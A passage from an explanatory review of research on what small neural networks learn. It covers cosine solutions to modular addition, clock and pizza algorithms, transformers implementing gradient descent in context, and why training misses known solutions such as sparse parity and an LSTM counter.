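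Some valid constructions never appeared in the trained networks. One of them, the product of two trios, has nine units per frequency. Weight decay offers a partial explanation. If q equally strong units together produce a given output, the sum of their squared weights grows in proportion to the cube root of q. That sum is therefore about 14% larger for nine units than for six, and about 13% smaller for four. Tian also proves that if one perfect solution is the product of a smaller one and another group, a path of zero loss connects the two solutions, along which weight decay can favour the smaller one.

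This explanation is incomplete. The six-unit construction has an angle that we can choose freely without changing the loss, but training strongly favoured values that make the group symmetric, and Tian doesn't explain why.

Another construction memorizes the addition table with one hidden unit for each of the p² sums. With p = 23 that takes 529 units, too many for Tian's 512-unit networks. But Tian also trained a 1,024-unit network for p = 23, and it too ended up with groups of four and six.

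### Why single frequencies have the largest margin

The match doesn't explain why training ends at cosines, since other weights also give the right answers. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) attributes the cosines to training's tendency toward large margins. The margin is the smallest gap, over all the sums, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, relative to the size of the weights.

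The proof starts with the average contribution of a single unit to the gap between right and wrong answers. This contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each frequency adds the product of its strengths in the unit's three lists of weights, provided that the phases match. Suppose the sum of the unit's squared weights is fixed. If that sum is divided equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls by a factor of about 2.83. The two products together are only 71% of what one frequency would have given. A unit therefore contributes most if it uses only one frequency.

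Morwani and colleagues then prove that a network with the largest possible margin has one frequency per unit, phases with γ = α + β, and at least one unit for every frequency. This holds under the following conditions:

- The network has squared activations, no biases and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units.
- The training data include the whole addition table, with p an odd prime.
- The size of the weights is measured by adding up the cubes of the units' lengths, where a unit's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

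The unusual measure of size grows with the cube of the weights, as does the network's output, so we can split a unit into smaller copies that together do the same job without changing the total size. Under the ordinary sum of squares, splitting a unit into two copies raises the total by 26%. The sum of squares therefore favours fewer units, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that every frequency will appear when it is used.

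When training uses cross-entropy with a penalty on the weights, the margin of the weights that minimize the loss approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. This gives a reason to expect cosines, which the formula alone doesn't, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds those weights. Morwani and colleagues also describe weights that fit every sum without using single frequencies, and these have a smaller margin.

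In experiments, networks with squared activations and the special penalty approached the largest margin, and nearly every unit had a single frequency. ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty came close. The strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a unit's input weights.

### How a random start turns into cosines

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how the frequencies develop during training. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so α = β, and the phase condition becomes γ = 2α. They trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on the whole table for p = 23 and found that every unit approached a single frequency with matching phases.

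For their proofs, they use squared activations and very small starting weights. The network then gives every answer nearly the same probability at first, and each frequency in each unit develops independently. Let r be the strength of a frequency in the unit's input weights, s its strength in the output weights, and D = 2α − γ its misalignment. Early in training, these quantities change approximately as follows:

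- dr/dt = 2p·r·s·cos D
- ds/dt = p·r²·cos D
- dD/dt = −p·(4s − r²/s)·sin D

From the starting points that He and colleagues analyse, D moves toward zero unless the phases are exactly opposite. Both strengths then grow, and they grow faster as they get larger. If the phases already match and r = √2·s, the equations reduce to ds/dt = 2p·s², whose solution becomes infinite in a finite time. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold when the stronger one becomes infinite. The approximation breaks down before then, but it shows how a small initial advantage can determine which frequency dominates. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate.

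Sharing the input weights also changes the output scores. The terms with α − β no longer have a stray phase, so they produce false peaks at 2n and 2m. For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the right answer scores 1.5, the false peaks at 1 and 3 score 0.25, and the other answers score −1. Measured from −1, the false peaks are half as high as the true one. The network still picks the right answer, but it needs larger weights to give it a high probability.

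Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues take the Fourier waves as given, and instead derive the waves from the training data. If the first number is fixed at x, the answer for a second number m is m + x, so the table shifts m by x. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. When the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these shifts, so it doesn't mix different frequencies.

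This method can predict patterns for other tasks before training. Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR on the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63. These data lead to Hadamard patterns, which consist of positive and negative values of equal size, rather than cosine waves. The units that grew during training developed these patterns.

They also compared their simplified equations with real training from the same random start, for p = 7 and 50 hidden units. About half of the units developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. There are three frequencies when p = 7, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. This is good evidence for a dynamics claim, but only for units that developed a clear frequency in a very small network.

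All of these analyses simplify ordinary training:

| Analysis | Activation | Data | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Squares | Whole table | The path from a random start to the best weights |
| Tian | Squares | Whole table | A full account of how training reaches the solutions |
| He and colleagues | Squares, with a partial result for ReLUs | Whole table | Larger weights and later training |
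| Wang and colleagues | Smooth near zero | Whole table, with estimates for missing or wrong labels | Smaller terms in the gradient, which matter once weights grow |

He et al. report that training with squared activations is often unstable, because a few well-aligned units grow much faster than the rest. ReLU networks train more reliably, but each unit keeps only approximately to one frequency.

The amount of weight decay can determine whether a network finds the rule. Wang and colleagues trained networks with a smooth activation on 80% of the table for p = 113, with one in ten training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks memorized the training data and got almost none of the test sums right. With a coefficient of 0.0001, they got almost all of them right, but with 0.001, training failed. Gromov's networks found the rule without weight decay, but they were trained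 with squared loss and no wrong labels.

The cosines also take longer to emerge when part of the table is missing from the training data. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay, it first fitted the training examples with a noisy mixture of frequencies. It could also answer a test sum such as 4 + 3 if 3 + 4 was in the training data, because it uses the same weights for both inputs. It failed on sums it had seen in neither order. Weight decay then gradually removed the weaker frequencies, and test accuracy rose toward 100%.

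### What ReLU networks have in common with the formula

The formula isn't exact for ReLUs, but two experiments suggest that trained ReLU networks contain much of it. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network, then replaced the ReLUs with other functions without changing the weights. With squares or absolute values, the network still got every sum right. With z or z³, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The reason is that a ReLU computes σ(z) = ½(z + |z|). If the phases are evenly spread, the contributions from z cancel between units, leaving only those from |z|, which behaves much like z².

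Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, separated the part of the trained weights that matches the formula from the rest. They trained ReLU networks for p = 113 on data with many wrong labels. For each unit, they kept only the strongest frequency in the output weights and the same frequency in the input weights. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, this filtered network got almost all test sums right. The discarded part mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

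The filter forces each unit to have a single frequency, so the single frequencies aren't evidence of a match. But it doesn't change the phases set by training, and the network would be unlikely to give right answers if they were random. Liu and Lu also measured the phases and found that they approximately satisfy γ = α + β. The match therefore applies to part of each network's weights, and the complete network can behave quite differently.

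### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with the same cosine inputs can still compute the answer in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 59. A transformer represents each symbol by a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. Its attention mechanism calculates how much each position should draw on the others, which lets the network multiply quantities from different inputs.

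In many of the trained networks, the embeddings placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that such a network adds the angles of the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It needs multiplication, because the cosine of a sum of angles contains products of sines and cosines.

The alternative, which they call the pizza algorithm, takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This needs absolute values, which ReLUs can easily produce. If w = 2πk/p, the two algorithms give the answer q these scores:

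- Clock: cos(w(n + m − q))
- Pizza: |cos(w(n − m)/2)|·cos(w(n + m − q))

The clock's score has the same form as the wanted term in Gromov's formula. The extra factor in the pizza's score is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

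This weakness lets us identify the algorithm from the scores. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant. When they kept only one of the circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula only 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of the sums and three circles for 91%, since pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. With three circles, the ordinary transformer was right on every sum, and its scores for right answers depended much less on the difference between the two numbers, as we would expect from the clock formula.

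To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they varied the strength of attention continuously between these two designs. Networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a clock. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms.

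Clocks and pizzas don't cover all the solutions either. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% met the strict test for circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the other embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks compute their answers. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has circular embeddings, though finding them does narrow down the possible algorithms.

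### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of elements with an operation for combining them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the cosine solution to any finite group. They use representations, which assign a matrix R(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. To combine a and b, the network scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

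R(a)·R(b)·R(c⁻¹)

If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, we can use rotations by the angle 2πkn/p. The trace is then 2cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), which is twice the clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues examined the networks' weights and scores, ran experiments that removed parts of the networks, and concluded that the networks consistently learn this algorithm. The representations a network used, and the order in which they developed, varied arbitrarily from run to run.

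In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues explain similar networks using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For instance, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset. If one rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, together they move object 1 to place 5. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined rearrangement without any matrix multiplication.

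The same weights can fit both explanations. Suppose a unit's weights are 1 for the 24 rearrangements in this coset and 0 for the other 96. After we subtract the average of 0.2, the weights belong entirely to one four-dimensional representation. Finding that a unit's weights belong to one representation therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. This ambiguity doesn't arise for addition modulo a prime, because that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0.

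Margin maximization doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns what the weights are and the dispute is about how the network uses them. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for some groups, the weights with the largest margin use one representation per hidden unit. For rearrangements of five objects, their theorem requires at least 1,190 hidden units, and the units in their trained networks did concentrate on single representations.

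In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) tried to unify the two accounts and test explanations more strictly. They used their explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If an explanation misses something the network depends on, the bound will be low, even if the explanation fits the pattern of the weights.

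## Do trained transformers run the algorithm that was constructed for them?

Researchers disagreed about clocks, pizzas and cosets because they trained the networks first and looked for an algorithm afterwards. For linear regression, one group wrote down the weights before checking whether training produced them. Their construction needs only one transformer layer, so it is far simpler than the transformers that researchers compile from whole programs.

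### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

A transformer represents each input token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, uses the softmax function to turn the dot products into positive fractions that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the sum by another matrix, the projection, and adds the result to the token. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the dot products directly.

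In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, or prompt, without changing the network's weights. For linear regression, the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule, and a new x without its y. Each prompt has a different rule, so the network has to infer it from the pairs.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues give weights with which one linear attention layer does this by gradient descent. Each token holds a pair (x, y), and the new input becomes the token (x, 0). The queries and keys copy x and drop y. The value is W₀x − y, where W₀ is the starting guess for the rule, and the projection multiplies by η/N, where N is the number of pairs. The layer therefore changes the y of every token to

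yⱼ + (η/N)·Σᵢ(W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error over the pairs would change W₀ by ΔW = −(η/N)·Σᵢ(W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. So the layer subtracts ΔW·xⱼ from each yⱼ. Its own weights don't change, but its output is what a small linear model would give after one training step.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.2 and W₀ = 0. The new slope is 0.2 × ½ × (1·2 + 2·4) = 1. For a new input of 3, the network predicts 3, but the true value is 6. More layers with the same weights take further steps, because each layer subtracts what the model has already explained and leaves the rest for the next:

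| After layer | y stored with x = 1 | y stored with x = 2 | y stored with x = 3 | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The new input's token collects the prediction with a minus sign, which the network reverses at the end.

A learning rate of 0.4 would give the right slope here in a single step. But if both inputs were 1, a step at that rate would go only 40% of the way to the right slope. The learning rate is part of the network's weights, so it has to be the same for every prompt.

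### Comparing trained layers with the construction

To test the construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on prompts with ten pairs, where each x was ten numbers between −1 and 1. They started from small random weights and used 2,048 new prompts per training step. For the constructed layer, they chose the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts. They didn't tune this rate to make the constructed layer resemble the trained ones, so the choice of rate couldn't by itself make them match.

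The trained and constructed layers reached the same loss, about 0.2. The loss is this high because a single step, even with the best learning rate, leaves about half the squared error of always predicting 0. On 10,000 new prompts, the two layers made nearly the same predictions. Their sensitivities, which measure how much a prediction changes with each number in the new input, were also nearly the same, with a cosine similarity close to the maximum of 1. Because the prediction is linear in the new input, these sensitivities are the slopes of the implied linear model.

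Two different algorithms could still give similar answers, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. The layer's function depends only on two matrix products, one of the key and query weights and one of the projection and value weights. Multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the function unchanged. They corrected for this rescaling with a single number, then averaged the trained products with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. Averaging networks that compute the same function can break it, as it did for the two XOR networks with their units in different orders, so the equal loss is good evidence that the trained weights match the construction up to rescaling.

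The match also held outside the range of the training data. When the inputs or the hidden slopes were larger than in training, both layers' losses rose together. When the researchers applied each layer repeatedly, each one quickly diverged, but scaling every update by 0.75 made both improve steadily for 50 steps.

Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 prompts did not align with gradient descent, but layers trained on more than 2,048 different prompts aligned almost perfectly. With some random initial weights, training made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly fell to the level of gradient descent. Giving the layer two attention heads, which are sets of attention weights that work in parallel, removed these delays.

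### Where deeper and more realistic networks differ

Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To explain this, von Oswald and colleagues extended the construction to a method they call GD++, in which each layer also replaces each input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x. Here I is the identity matrix, the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt, and γ is a small positive number.

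The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and γ is 0.1, the curvatures become 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 and 4 × 0.6² = 1.44. These are closer together, so a single learning rate suits both directions better.

GD++ matched the predictions of a trained two-layer network that uses the same weights in both layers, and averaging the weights worked again. With five separate layers, GD++ still matched the predictions almost perfectly after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Deeper networks have more ways to shift scale from one layer to another, and the single-number correction doesn't remove all of them. The five-layer result is therefore better evidence that the networks run the same algorithm than that they have the same weights.

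The match was also weaker with softmax, which real transformers use. A single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, and their weights suggest this was because the unwanted parts had nearly opposite values in the two heads and cancelled. Adding layer normalization, another standard component, also weakened the match.

Ordinary prompts don't put x and y in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them separate tokens, two-layer networks took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the loss dropped, each token's output from the first layer began to depend strongly on the next token. The first layer was apparently copying each y into the same token as its x, leaving only the second layer for gradient descent. The researchers couldn't train this network without softmax in the first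 layer.

### Why training a single layer leads there

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that one gradient step has the lowest loss of any function that a single linear attention layer can compute. They draw the inputs and the hidden slopes from standard normal distributions and add noise to each y. The best possible prediction would come from ridge regression, a version of least squares with a penalty on large slopes, but this needs the inverse of a matrix that depends on the prompt, which the layer can't compute. One gradient step is still the best the layer can do even if a random neural network generates the y values, so the limits of the architecture explain much of the result.

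Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow some directions of the input to vary more than others. The best layer then performs a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the multiplier is

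1 / ((1 + 1/n)·λ + (total variance)/n)

where n is the number of pairs in the prompt. If two inputs have variances of 4 and 1, the multipliers approach ¼ and 1 for long prompts. For ten pairs, they are only about 0.20 and 0.63, because a short prompt gives a less reliable gradient and favours smaller steps.

For prompts with one input of variance 1 and two pairs, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.5. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the resulting slope is 2.5, so the prediction at x = 3 is 7.5 instead of 6. This learning rate is the best on average, but it is too high for this prompt because the inputs are larger than usual.

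Ahn and colleagues prove weaker results for more than one layer. With two layers, they find a global minimum, but only when many weights are fixed at zero and the remaining matrices are symmetric. For any number of layers, they show that the loss becomes almost flat at certain weights that perform preconditioned gradient descent. If the layers can also transform the inputs, and the inputs have equal variance in all directions, these weights perform GD++. Training could stop at such points, but the theorem doesn't show that training reaches them or that they are minima.

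Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks from random starting values, using five inputs with variances between 0.0625 and 1, and averaged the results over five runs. The loss fell almost to zero, and the trained matrices approached the preconditioned solution while their distance from plain gradient descent stayed about the same. However, the researchers fixed many of the other weights in advance to suit the theory, so part of the match did not come from training.

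Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training a single layer reaches the global minimum, and that the solution is the preconditioned gradient descent step with the same multipliers. If all inputs have variance 1, preconditioning only sets the learning rate, and the solution matches the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, no noise, an unlimited supply of prompts and infinitely small training steps. It also assumes that the key-query and projection-value products start with zeros where the final solution has zeros, and that the remaining weights start small and balanced in size. Training then only has to adjust the part that the solution uses. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues started without this structure, so they support the claim for ordinary random starting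 weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also implies that the trained layer will fail when the variance of its inputs changes, because its multipliers depend on the variance of the training inputs. Suppose a layer trained on long prompts with variance 1 receives a long prompt with variance 4. Its gradient is then four times as large as in training, and so are its predictions. Zhang and colleagues show that training a single linear layer on a mixture of variances doesn't fix this. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax handled such changes better, so those networks can't simply be taking one step with a fixed preconditioner.

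### Does this explain language models?

The networks in these studies were trained only on regression prompts. Language models are trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerges along the way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that results from networks trained on regression provide little evidence about language models. The constructions show that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but not that pretraining on text produces such weights.

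One of their arguments compares the construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the constructed key and query weights would be zero, while a much smaller share of LLaMA's weights are near zero. This difference is weak evidence, because rotating all queries and keys together makes many of the zero weights nonzero without changing the dot products. A network can also store x and y in rotated coordinates.

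The order of the examples provides a stronger argument. The construction adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders and asked it to classify another. Its output probabilities varied much more across orders than when they trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent, even using variants that process one example at a time. In-context learning in LLaMA as a whole is therefore not equivalent to gradient descent on a batch of examples. Some of its layers could still take gradient steps, because the sensitivity to order could arise from how language models encode the positions of tokens and let each token draw only on earlier ones.

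Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the examples. They used four text classification tasks and up to eight examples. The two methods favoured different next tokens, and fine-tuning was usually less accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning was 42% accurate with eight examples and 69% accurate with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model may use examples in the prompt mainly to recognize a task it already knows.

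This experiment counts against other researchers' claim that in-context learning is a hidden form of fine-tuning. It tests the construction less directly, because Shen and colleagues changed either the whole model or the value weights of one layer, while the construction trains a small linear model that exists only in the numbers passing through the network. They acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible sub-models inside LLaMA.

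In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues already expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, although they suggested that language models use similar mechanisms. Ahn and colleagues defend the simplified setting by citing evidence that training algorithms behave similarly on linear and practical transformers. Linear transformers are therefore useful for studying training, but two networks can train similarly and still learn different algorithms. Shen and colleagues concede that the claim they tested, which covers every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong. A weaker claim would still need supporting evidence from inside a language model, and researchers have so far compared weights only in small networks trained on regression.

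### Training that finds a faster method

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others. The Heavy-Ball method speeds it up by adding momentum, which is a fraction of the previous change:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ·(gradient at wₜ) + βₜ·(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

With curvatures of 1 and 4, the best fixed learning rate for plain gradient descent is 0.4, which multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step. Heavy-Ball with α = 4/9 and β = 1/9 eventually multiplies the error by about 1/3 at each step.

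Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, show that a transformer can arrive at this method without seeing an example of it. Their network has one linear attention layer and has to output the hidden slopes themselves. It does so in several steps, adding each new estimate to its input before making the next. This is a simple form of chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Training has two stages:

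- The network first learns to imitate the estimates of plain gradient descent.
- It then trains on the true slopes, with a loss that compares them with each of its own estimates.

After the first stage, the network performs about as well as gradient descent. After the second, its accuracy closely matches that of a Heavy-Ball method with the best αₜ and βₜ for each step. Cai and Cao tested networks with 12 and 16 inputs, twice as many pairs as inputs, and up to 24 steps.

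In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each step starts only from the result of the one before. Cai and Cao's network keeps all the earlier estimates in the input, so the layer can also use the change between the last two. To do this, it has to distinguish the latest estimate from older ones. When Cai and Cao removed the codes that mark each estimate's position, the network performed like plain gradient descent even after both stages.

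The trained network can combine all its earlier estimates, so it doesn't literally follow the Heavy-Ball formula. Its estimates are still close to Heavy-Ball's because, in this setting, Heavy-Ball with the best coefficients is the most accurate method of this general type for a given number of steps. The second-stage loss penalizes error at every step, so lowering it pushes the network toward the same estimates. Cai and Cao prove that, in the second half of the sequence, the network's estimate t + 1 is close to Heavy-Ball's estimate t, which puts the network one step behind.

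The theorem covers both stages of training, but under strict assumptions. Most weights start at zero, one block stays at zero, and each prompt has at least ten times as many pairs as inputs. The number of inputs must also grow very quickly with the required accuracy. Ignoring a constant factor, a relative error of 10% requires on the order of 10¹² inputs. The experiments are much closer to ordinary training, with random starting weights, no fixed blocks and the Adam optimizer.

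Even there, the network had to learn plain gradient descent in the first stage before training could reach the faster method. When Cai and Cao trained randomly initialized networks directly on the true slopes, the gradients grew too large for the computer to represent, and lower learning rates only delayed the failure. These runs used the same architecture and final loss as the successful ones.

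## Why can training miss a solution that is known to exist?

Researchers have studied several causes of failures like the one in Cai and Cao's direct training runs. The gradient may carry almost no information about the target, the solution may not be a minimum of the training loss, tiny errors in the weights may ruin it, or it may look nothing like the networks that random starting weights produce.

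### Parity and the missing signal

The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For two bits this is XOR, and the XOR formula extends to any number of bits. If s is the sum of n bits, the network is

σ(s) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2) − 2σ(s − 3) + …

with n units and the last knot at n − 1. The slope alternates between 1 and −1, so the output is 0 at every even sum and 1 at every odd one. For three ones, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. To get the parity of only some of the bits, we set the input weights of the others to 0. There are 2ⁿ such functions, one for each subset of bits, and a small network can compute any of them.

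*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested whether training finds these networks. They picked a random subset of d bits as the target and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is more than enough. The task became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks were still no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

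To explain this, they compared the gradients for different targets. Suppose the target h(x) is 1 or −1, the network's output is p(x), and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x))·∇p(x)

where ∇p(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. Only the average of h(x)·∇p(x) depends on the target, and it measures how strongly each slope correlates with the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones: its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to its own mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇p(x), the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is therefore at most G²/2^d.

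For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that identifies the target is typically no larger than G/33,000. Training programs estimate the gradient from a random batch of B examples, which gives a sampling error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to G/33,000 would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are different inputs. The bound holds for any architecture and any weights, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't solve the problem.

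The training data contain enough information to find the subset. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it from slightly more than d examples. The failure is therefore specific to methods that rely on gradients. Setting the weights by formula avoids the problem because it requires knowing the subset in advance.

This argument doesn't fully prove that gradient descent must fail, because the formal version assumes that each gradient comes with a tiny arbitrary error. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from exact gradients on a list of random inputs, and suggests that gradient descent could learn random parities from carefully chosen starting weights. The argument also requires that the subset of bits be unknown. If the target is always the parity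 of all the bits, there is only one candidate and the bound is useless. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on that task in the 1980s.

The signal is much stronger if only a few bits matter. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, so the bound on the signal rises from G/33,000 to about G/64. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on such sparse parities with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a new random batch for each step. They tried 15 network set-ups on 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. For k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps needed grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, although it grew faster for larger n.

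In most of these runs, the error hardly changed for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence suggests that this was not a lucky find in a random search, although it looks like one. In a million runs, none finished unusually early, and the starting weights affected the finishing time much more than the random choice of examples did.

The early progress comes from a slight difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. If each bit is coded as 1 or −1, the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. The gradient for a unit's weight on bit i depends on how well the unit's on-off pattern correlates with the parity times bit i. A relevant bit cancels out of this product and leaves k − 1 bits, while an irrelevant bit makes it k + 1. On-off patterns usually correlate better with products of fewer bits, so the two kinds of bits get different gradients. Barak and colleagues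 call this difference a Fourier gap and show that training gradually amplifies it, long before the error improves.

### A perfect counter with the wrong loss

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a few numbers in memory. Its gates control how much it adds to each number, how much of the number it keeps and how much it passes on. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. After the first b, the rest of the string is fixed, but a network has to count the a's and b's to predict it correctly.

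The hand-built LSTM has three numbers in memory. Two stay at 1, and the third rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. The S-shaped tanh function sets these amounts, and input weights of 127 and −127 push them almost exactly to 1 and −1. Biases of 127 keep the memory gates fully open, so the count doesn't fade. After an a, the network assigns a probability of 70% to another a and 30% to a b, which are the true probabilities. After a b, it predicts another b if the count is above zero and the end of the string if it is zero, and this works for every n.

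Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and selected the network with the lowest validation loss. It was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it started accepting strings with one b too few. One of its memory values worked as a counter, but the count drifted. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

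To find out whether a better search could have helped, they changed the weights of both networks in random directions and recorded the lowest training loss near each one:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × sum of absolute weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × sum of squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
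| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the weights as fractions, plus the number needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. A weight of 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes many more bits to write down than a weight of 1/10, although it is a smaller number.

Only description length favours the hand-built network. L1 and L2 regularization penalize it heavily because it has large weights, whose squares alone sum to about 403,000. Without a penalty, the true probabilities aren't the best fit to a finite sample. If the true probability that b follows a is 30%, but b follows 31% of the a's in the training data, predicting 31% gives a lower training loss.

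This shows that the exact hand-built weights aren't a minimum, but it doesn't explain the drifting count, because a network can change its prediction from 30% to 31% and still count perfectly. A better explanation is that long strings are rare. A string with n = 73 comes up about once in 700 billion strings, so miscounting there has almost no effect on the loss. The description-length result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any random change turns a round number into a long fraction, so the test favours any network with round weights.

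Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested the same idea by starting gradient descent from perfect or nearly perfect networks. The table shows how far the test loss was above its theoretical optimum, in per cent:

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
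| n a's, n b's, then n c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Matched brackets | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

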